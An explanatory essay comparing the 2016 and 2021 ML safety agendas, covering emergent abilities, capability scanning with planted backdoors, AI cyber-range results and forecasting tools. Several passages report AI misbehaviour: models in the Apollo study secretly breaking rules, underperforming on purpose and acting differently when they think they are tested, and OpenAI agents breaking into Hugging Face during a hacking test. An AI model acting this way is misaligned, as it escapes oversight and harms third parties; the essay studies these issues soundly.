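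Emergent capabilities fit poorly into the 2016 categories. Suppose a company builds a model to answer customers' questions, and the model can also write working malware for anyone who asks. The company may have chosen a sensible objective and collected enough data, and the model may answer customers perfectly. The danger comes from an ability that the designers never specified and so had no reason to test for.

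### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The agenda's leading example is arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, described the GPT-3 family, eight models of different sizes. They did not explicitly teach any of the models arithmetic.

The researchers wrote 2,000 random problems for each kind of sum. The model's prompt contained 50 solved examples and a new problem, which the model had to answer exactly. This method, called few-shot prompting, does not change the model's weights.

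| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The first six rows alone give little reason to expect the last one. The largest model also solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

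Memorisation seems unlikely to explain the largest model's better arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating the answers.

The sizes in the table are unevenly spaced, which exaggerates the last jump. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, while each earlier step was less than a threefold increase. But the spacing doesn't explain the rise from 12% to 56% on two-digit addition, which came with only a doubling in size.

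Other abilities followed different patterns as the models grew. Accuracy at restoring a word whose letters had been shifted in a cycle rose fairly steadily, from 5% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. Every model scored below 0.5% at reversing the spelling of a word. A developer planning a larger model would want to know in advance which of these patterns a dangerous ability will follow.

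### Late learning and unexpected prompts

An ability can also appear as training continues, without any change in the model's size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the gaps in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1.

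The network was trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn any structure from the equations themselves. It answered almost all its training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed barely above chance, about 1%, until around step 100,000, and was almost perfect by about step 1,000,000.

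Hendrycks and colleagues cite this work because the score on the training data could not be used to predict the new capability. An engineer who watched only that score might have stopped after a few thousand steps, concluding that the network had memorised its examples. With longer training, the network would have learned to divide while its training score stayed the same.

However, this is weak evidence about large models. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and Power and colleagues found that the effect was typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule. With more data, performance on the two halves improved at closer to the same time. The change was also less sudden than it looks on a graph with a logarithmic axis, which compresses the steps between 100,000 and 1,000,000, where most of the run lies.

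In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced grokking, the delay between fitting the training examples and succeeding on new ones, on images, language and molecules, and removed it from tables of arithmetic operations. They trace it to a difference in how training error and test error change with the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training examples while still failing on others. If they are right, engineers can influence whether the delay occurs.

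The agenda's next example is CLIP, the model that learned from images and their captions. After OpenAI released it, users combined it with image generators and eventually found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (software for making video game graphics) to the request made the pictures markedly better, although CLIP itself had not changed since its release.

This is the most awkward of the three examples for anyone who tests models, because a failed test may only show that the tester used the wrong prompt. With no solved problems in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got 15.4% of two-digit additions right, so a tester who tried only that prompt would have reported that the model could hardly add. With one solved problem in the prompt, it got 73.0% right, which was better than the 55.5% it got with 50.

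### Scanning models for dangerous abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that large research groups scan their models for many abilities not yet observed, focusing on those that could create or reduce hazards. They want a growing collection of tests that might check whether a model will run malicious code that a user supplies, produce illegal material, or write convincing but false text on any subject.

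A more ambitious proposal is to predict what a model can do from its weights alone. This might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out, avoiding the difficulty with CLIP. But it would require a much better understanding of neural networks than researchers had. The agenda also encourages work on predicting future models' abilities from those of existing ones.

If a scan for hidden functions finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the scan may be poor. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest testing detectors by planting hidden functions in a model, as an attacker plants a backdoor, and checking whether the detector finds them. If a detector finds all 20 functions that a team plants, it could still miss up to 14% of such functions, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because an ability that emerged during training may not resemble anything the team planted.

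If a scan finds a dangerous capability, developers have to try either to train models that never acquire it or to make an existing model forget it. A clean result is hard to interpret here too. A model that no longer explains how to build a bomb may have lost all or only part of the knowledge, or may still give the explanation in response to a different prompt.

### From trip wires to covert behaviour

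The closest thing to these tests in 2016 was the trip wire, a loophole left in deliberately to reveal reward hacking. The designer of a trip wire already knows the agent can exploit the loophole and wants to find out whether it will, whereas researchers use a capability scan to find out what the agent can do.

In the 2016 agenda, designers deliberately add flaws to the agent's environment to test the agent, while in the 2021 agenda, researchers add them to the model to test their detector.

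Both methods can fail if a model recognises the test. Amodei and colleagues warned of this problem with trip wires. Hendrycks and colleagues extend the worry to monitoring in general, since training might accidentally reward a model for behaving well only while people are watching.

They give two precedents. The biologist Charles Ofria worked with simple programs, called digital organisms, that copy themselves and evolve. They evolved to detect when he was monitoring them, "played dead", and behaved differently once the monitoring had ended. The second precedent is Volkswagen's cars that cheated on emissions tests, which are weaker evidence because engineers designed them to cheat. Nobody designed the organisms to play dead, and they had no intentions of their own. The behaviour evolved because it helped programs pass the check, and selection favoured those that passed.

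### The dispute over emergence

A year after the 2021 agenda, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of cases from earlier work. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Its broader idea of emergence, that quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour, comes from an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both safety agendas. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972).

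In many reported cases of emergent capabilities, performance stays close to random guessing over a large range of model sizes and then rises well above it. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, for example, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how a model's failure can mislead experts. Given one example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its architecture or the way it learned from text, and they proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion.

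Wei and colleagues do not think each ability appears at a fixed model size. Simple arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. A rule that required safety tests only above a certain size could therefore miss smaller models that gained the same abilities through better data or training.

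Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can produce these sudden jumps in capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match rise sharply with scale, while the underlying measures, like the probability of each piece of the answer, improve smoothly and predictably.

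Suppose the answers to a set of sums are ten digits long, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is:

exact-match accuracy = p¹⁰

| Model | Accuracy per digit | Three-digit answers fully right | Ten-digit answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
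| C | 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| F | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model's accuracy per digit is ten percentage points higher than the previous model's, but on ten-digit answers the first three models seem almost useless and the last one perfect. Ordinary testing makes this impression stronger. If researchers test only models A, C and F, the scores are 0.1%, 2.8% and 100%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes such sparse sampling of a curve as part of the illusion. A short test also hides early progress. With 100 questions, there is about a 91% chance that model A gets none right.

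Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring might make gradual gains look like emergence, and they measured the models' cross-entropy loss on six of the tasks. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model still almost never gives that answer. On all six tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen.

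They still thought the explanation was incomplete because it did not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance, and because many emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise.

The GPT-3 figures support some of this caution. If every two-digit addition problem had a three-digit answer and errors in each digit were independent, 2% of answers right would mean about 27% accuracy per digit, 11.9% would mean 49%, and 55.5% would mean 82%. By this estimate, accuracy per digit rises by 22 points over the first six models and by 33 points in the next doubling of model size. The conversion is rough because about half of the answers have two digits and a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong. Still, it suggests that the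 scoring method accounts for part, but not all, of the jump.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. A model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 40% gets no credit if it gives another option 45%. One could instead score the probability of the right option, which tends to rise smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, argues against this because the score should measure whether the model can distinguish right options from wrong ones. A model that raises the probability of all four options from 5% to 25% has learned to answer with one of the options, but not which one is right.

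Du and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. For a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared errors over the options, so lower is better. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A metric that improves smoothly can therefore obscure when a model begins to understand a task, just as one that jumps sharply can obscure earlier progress.

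They propose comparing models by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, instead of by size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They report that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics.

Another objection concerns the word "ability". According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). On this view, a larger model has become better at picking up a task from examples, which affects many scores at once, rather than acquiring a separate skill for each task.

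### What the dispute leaves of the safety argument

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jumps are less mysterious, and developers could anticipate some of them by measuring how often a model completes each step of a dangerous task, rather than waiting for it to complete the whole task. This usefully corrects the 2021 agenda, which describes the jumps as spontaneous and contains little about how the choice of score affects them.

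But the harm may depend on the sharp score. A bomb that is 90% correctly built may not explode, and a break-in that fails at the last of ten steps may steal nothing. If each step of a ten-step attack works independently 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time, as for model D. At 99% per step, it works about 90% of the time. The danger to the victim therefore rises suddenly even though the model improved gradually.

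Success also depends on the person using the model. If an attacker can retry each step once, the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A test that allows no retries would seriously underestimate what this attacker could do.

A smooth metric also helps only if researchers choose it in advance. They can do that for addition because they already know they want to measure it. But the worry in 2021 was partly about abilities that nobody had thought to measure, and the choice of metric doesn't affect that. It also doesn't affect the CLIP example, in which users found a better prompt for a model that had stopped changing. The case for scanning therefore doesn't depend on whether the curves are sharp.

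### Thresholds and test recognition

AI companies have since adopted a version of the 2021 proposal. They test new models for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger protection when a model reaches a stated level. The higher levels in OpenAI's system, the Preparedness Framework, are High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

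Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution rather than release is sensible when tests may miss an ability. It also means that a designation is not always evidence that a company has demonstrated the ability.

OpenAI did not claim to have removed the skill from Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Making a model refuse is easier than removing a skill, but the skill stays in the weights, and a new prompt might bring it out.

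Some thresholds require a judgement of degree that no single score can settle, and the company making that judgement also wants to sell the model. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

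Scanning for hazardous capabilities can itself be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test of their hacking skills. Better isolation would reduce this danger, but it may also make the test more artificial and so easier for a model to recognise.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training against this behaviour reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, and they acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers could not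 rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

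## Systemic safety

The fourth area of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) covers dangers that come from the setting in which people run a system. A company that has thoroughly tested a model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests can still lose control of it if an intruder breaks into the computers it runs on. The company can also keep control of the model and use it recklessly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to that of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The technology was dependable, but misunderstanding and political turmoil brought the world close to catastrophe several times.

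In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named abuse and policy as related topics and left both to others. They also mentioned a separate group of researchers working on the safety and security of systems that interact with the physical world. That group had formally verified the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

The problems under these 2016 headings arise from machine learning itself. The 2021 paper also proposes using machine learning to improve computer security and to help leaders make better-informed decisions.

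### Machine learning for cyber defence

An intruder could take over a sound model. Some models may also be too dangerous to spread and will need to be kept on secure computers. In a 2023 summary of the agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues add that attackers may have strong incentives to steal such models.

The 2021 paper's other argument is about the cost of attacks. Security often works by making an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose a break-in would earn a criminal $500,000 and has a 5% chance of success. If it takes $100,000 of skilled labour, the criminal would lose $75,000 on average. If software can do the work for $200, the attempt is profitable on average even with a 0.1% chance of success, and the criminal can try thousands of targets.

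Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this risk speculative, but noted that neural networks were quickly learning to write code and that very little research applied deep learning to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only one of their twelve problems that they gave the top mark for both neglectedness and tractability.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) suggests models that detect intruders and impersonators, recognise disguised malicious code, or notice when a program sends data over the network that it should not. Another model might predict the next phase of an attack. Researchers could judge its warnings by how early they come, how many are right, how many attacks they miss and how well they explain the danger. Models that write code might also find and repair vulnerabilities.

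In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues ask researchers to concentrate on clearly defensive techniques. People who defend networks have traditionally learned much by attacking them, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this link between attack and defense to weaken. Attackers of machine learning systems already had a large advantage over defenders, and attackers of ordinary software might gain one too.

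Finding vulnerabilities is hard to fit under this rule, since a list of flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The argument for including it is that developers can search first. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and each scan with a certain model has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of other scans. If the developers scan once and fix what they find, an attacker who scans the released program with the same model has about an 85% chance of finding a remaining flaw. If the developers scan twice before release, that chance falls to about 17%. But this advantage exists only if someone still maintains the software and users install the fixes.

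### Cyber-range results in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how far cyberattacks have been automated. It does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

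AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. Zero Energy is a better protected network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Runs that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
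| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth was cut short) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, a gap at least as large as 3 to 6 in favour of the newer version of Mythos Preview would arise nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally able. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI result of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, so that figure also changed. The difference between none and all on Zero Energy is much too large to be chance.

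AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about threefold a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, the test suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it can hardly measure the newest models.

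In Zero Energy, the models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution.

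This supports the 2021 argument about cost, although Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined that someone might fine-tune a leading model for hacking, and the Astra models are general-purpose systems. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, AISI suggests that gains in reasoning and autonomy may explain the improvement in models' cyber skills. If that is right, developers cannot avoid the problem simply by not training models to hack.

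Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or artificial, responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. But the result may also understate the danger, because AISI expects that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

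*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. It found that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests presumably used different definitions of "hardened". The definition matters because OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for instance, carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

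Safeguards also protect people only from models that a company controls. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on those tasks between January and April 2027.

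### What defenders have gained

There is much less evidence on defence. In its May post, AISI wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but it gave no figures. Finding vulnerabilities is also the least clearly defensive item on the 2021 list. The ranges provide almost no evidence about intrusion detection because nobody was there to respond to an alarm. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

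One result from Irregular is mildly encouraging for detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of the evasion tests, compared with 51%. If attackers get better at breaking in but not at hiding, defenders have a chance to catch them. However, this is one firm's set of tasks, and an attack that finishes in hours may be over before anyone reads the alert.

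The 2021 paper's judgement that cybersecurity would become important has held up well. It is still unknown whether machine learning helps defenders more than attackers, and the paper did not claim that it would.

### Forecasts and overlooked questions

The second systemic problem is informed decision making, for which Hendrycks and colleagues propose two kinds of tool to help political leaders and military command centres in a crisis.

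One kind of model would forecast events over the next few months or years, such as an epidemic or a border conflict. Human forecasters do this by gathering scattered information and assigning probabilities. A model could read more, work faster and consider more perspectives, and it might not favor any political party. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing it on pivotal past events, using only data from before each event.

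Researchers running such a test have to control a language model's training data as well as the documents they give it, because recent text includes the outcomes of past events. They also have to include crises that did not end in disaster, because a test built only from famous disasters would pick the wrong tool. Suppose 10 of 100 crises led to war. On those ten, a forecaster who always gives a 90% chance of war has a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, while one who always gives 10% scores 0.81. On all 100 crises, the first forecaster scores 0.73 and the second 0.09.

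Hendrycks and Steinhardt soon worked on this problem themselves. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) combined questions from forecasting tournaments with news articles sorted by date, so that a model was given only what a person could have read at the time. The models did far worse than human forecasters. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, again including Steinhardt, built a system that searches for news and reasons about it before answering. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

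In 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting platform, for the first time. This makes the 2021 proposal look much less speculative. However, luck has a considerable effect on a single season's results, and a short contest favours questions that resolve soon. The win is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can forecast the rare crises that motivated the proposal.

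Good forecasts may also do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders might rely too much on a forecasting tool, or take more risks because they have it. For example, a general who hears that an opponent has a 5% chance of retaliating may launch an attack he would not have risked without the forecast.

The other kind of tool would raise questions that nobody has asked. It could point to similar past situations, supply base rates (how often such situations have turned out a certain way), identify people a decision affects, or propose alternatives. This might help more than a better probability, since a forecaster can only answer the questions people ask. But the benefit is harder to measure than a forecast's accuracy, because a committee can rarely tell whether a consideration it overlooked would have changed the outcome.

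### The case against technical vocabulary

These proposals assume that better tools would make institutions safer. Raji and Dobbe (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Their short workshop paper responds to the 2016 agenda and cites nothing after 2020, so it is not a reply to the systemic area. For three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, they find a real case and ask what went wrong.

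For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes in the United States, blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but did not react, and the NTSB named overreliance on automation among the causes.

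In both cases, a safety mechanism existed and worked technically, but people did not use it, and the companies had not made sure that they would.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed subscribers' viewing records. Subscribers could sue because American law protects such records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law. The 2016 framing assumes a benevolent designer who overlooks something, but in this case the company benefited from a contest that harmed other people. Raji and Dobbe also include harms that occur before any system acts, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label data.

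As an example of the scalable oversight problem, Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journals. Its advice was often too general to use, and no doctor trusted it enough to try it on patients. Raji and Dobbe also say that Watson did not adjust to a new cancer drug, which was approved on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. They present the project's end as a result of this, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the project's end.

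The cases are few and deliberately chosen, and the labels don't always fit. The Tesla that mistook a truck for the sky looks more like a distributional shift problem than an exploration problem. A defender of the 2016 list could also reply that it was never meant to explain everything that goes wrong in a company. But the Uber and Tesla cases establish the main point that an engineer could solve the technical problem as stated without removing the immediate cause of the deaths.

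Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as in designing them, check its categories against real incidents, and give affected people a say. Zero Energy is a small example of the first point, because a misconfigured router changed what the test measured.

### How much of this the 2021 area answers

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" accepts that institutions cause failures. It discusses Boeing's shortcuts, companies that lied about cigarettes, and the gap between corporate incentives and the public interest. Its monitoring section uses organisations that run dangerous machinery as a model. In this respect it improves considerably on the 2016 list.

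The remedies address less of the criticism. They mostly supply information, but Uber's managers already had a way to watch their operators and did not use it. A forecast would not have changed Netflix's interests either, although an advisory system that identified the subscribers as stakeholders might have made them harder to overlook. The closest match is a passing suggestion that tools for auditing the industry could help regulators. The remedies give affected communities no new power to object, which is the part of the criticism that software cannot easily address.

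Hendrycks and colleagues call policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and concede that "techno-solutionism has limitations". But they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers and want to show them what they can do with their existing skills. They also say that the two problems they list are not exhaustive.

This is a fair defence of the paper's scope, since a machine learning researcher is probably more useful building an intrusion detector than writing regulation. The risk is that each field assumes the other will handle problems that fall between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a related pattern they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers divide up the work without asking how the pieces interact. They analysed the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers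 and found that both fields worry about inadequate governance, so they disagree less about whether institutions matter than about who should study them and how. Dobbe returned to his complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

Events in cybersecurity partly support the critics. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to know which systems they have and who owns them, take unnecessary services off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and practise responding to an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Machine learning can speed up the search for vulnerabilities, but an organisation that does not know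 who owns a server will still be slow to repair it.

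## How far large models explain the changes

Hendrycks and colleagues present their 2021 agenda partly as a response to recent large-scale models, which they name as a source of new safety challenges. They write that the success and emergent capabilities of modern systems call for "new angles of attack" even on old problems such as robustness. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since GPT-3 had come out about 16 months earlier.

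Hendrycks went further in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research. He thought the paper would have been far more confused a year earlier, because it took about a year after GPT-3 to get reoriented, and he called the change a paradigm shift. But he also said he had started collecting ideas for the paper five years before, around the time of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so some of its content probably predates GPT-3.

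The 2021 paper's case for starting early does not depend on large models either, since both of the following arguments would have worked just as well in 2016. The internet's designers built it for academic use without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that flaws in safety methods will take time to find, because a proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review in the nineteenth century and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

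The agendas' dates offer a rough test of whether large models explain the changes. A heading that appeared in an agenda before GPT-3 cannot be a result of GPT-3, though the model may have given people a reason to take the problem more seriously. If two agendas from late 2021 disagree about a problem, large models cannot fully explain the difference, because both groups had seen the same models. The other possible explanations are the audience, the value of extra work on each problem, and the writers' interests.

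### Writing for machine learning researchers

Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors wrote for the machine learning community, and that he wanted more than a third of it to work on safety. He thought research only about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would never attract that many people. The paper therefore avoids the term and only hints at existential risk, with phrases such as "permanent catastrophe". According to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

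However, Amodei and colleagues also wrote for machine learning researchers and avoided extreme scenarios. A shared audience explains the two papers' similarities better than their differences.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. Hendrycks noted that most machine learning researchers study areas such as text and vision and never use the standard equations and algorithms of reinforcement learning. He still expected that an existential catastrophe would probably require an agent that makes competent sequences of decisions, but he thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds and simulated robots. This is consistent with safe exploration no longer having its own heading and side effects being treated only briefly. But most researchers probably didn't use reinforcement learning in 2016 either, so the authors' view of their readers may have changed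 more than the readers did.

The 2022 post covers much of the same ground for people who already worry about existential risk, so a problem left off the 2021 list to avoid putting off academics would probably appear in it. Three areas do gain headings: power-averseness (getting models not to acquire more power than they need), transparency, and cooperative AI (reducing failures of cooperation among AI systems and people). Scalable oversight and safe exploration still have none, so concern about putting off academics does not explain their absence.

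### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate each of their twelve problems from one to three on three scales:

- Importance: a problem gets 1 if progress reduces the risk of catastrophes, 2 if it directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes, and 3 if those permanent catastrophes are among the more plausible ones.
- Neglectedness: 1 means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and 3 that few related papers consistently appear there.
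- Tractability: 1 means that even a large effort would probably not achieve much yet, and 3 that it would be highly fruitful, with some easy gains available.

The scales concern how much one more researcher could add. If progress on a problem grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, a newcomer adds ten times as much to a problem with 100 researchers as to one with 10,000. Even if the crowded problem were twice as important, the newcomer would do five times as much good on the less crowded one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a whole community should not choose problems this way, since the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded.

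The table gives the marks for importance, neglectedness and tractability, in that order, along with those of the closest areas in the 2022 post. The post may not use the scales in exactly the same way.

| Problem in 2021 | 2021 marks | Closest area in 2022 | 2022 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black swans and tail risks | 2, 2, 2 | No separate heading | – |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | Adversarial robustness | 3, 1, 2 |
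| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 2 |
| Representative outputs | 3, 2, 2 | Honest AI | 3, 3, 2 |
| | | Interpretable uncertainty | 2, 1, 2 |
| Hidden functionality | 3, 2, 2 | Trojan horse models | 3, 2, 2 |
| Value learning | 3, 2, 2 | Moral decision-making | 3, 3, 2 |
| Translating values into action | 2, 2, 3 | Moral decision-making | 3, 3, 2 |
| Proxy gaming | 3, 2, 2 | Possible additional area | – |
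| Value clarification | 2, 3, 1 | Automated moral philosophy | 3, 3, 1 |
| Unintended consequences | 2, 3, 1 | Irreversibility, a possible additional area | – |
| Cybersecurity | 2, 3, 3 | Cyberdefence | 2, 3, 3 |
| Informed decision making | 2, 2, 2 | Improving epistemics | 2, 3, 2 |

Problems could make the list despite the lowest mark on one criterion. Adversarial robustness had the lowest mark for neglectedness, and value clarification and unintended consequences had the lowest mark for tractability. The appendix rates only the problems that made the list, so readers can't check whether safe exploration would have scored worse. Amodei and colleagues had called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, which suggests a low mark for neglectedness, but a low mark there did not exclude adversarial robustness.

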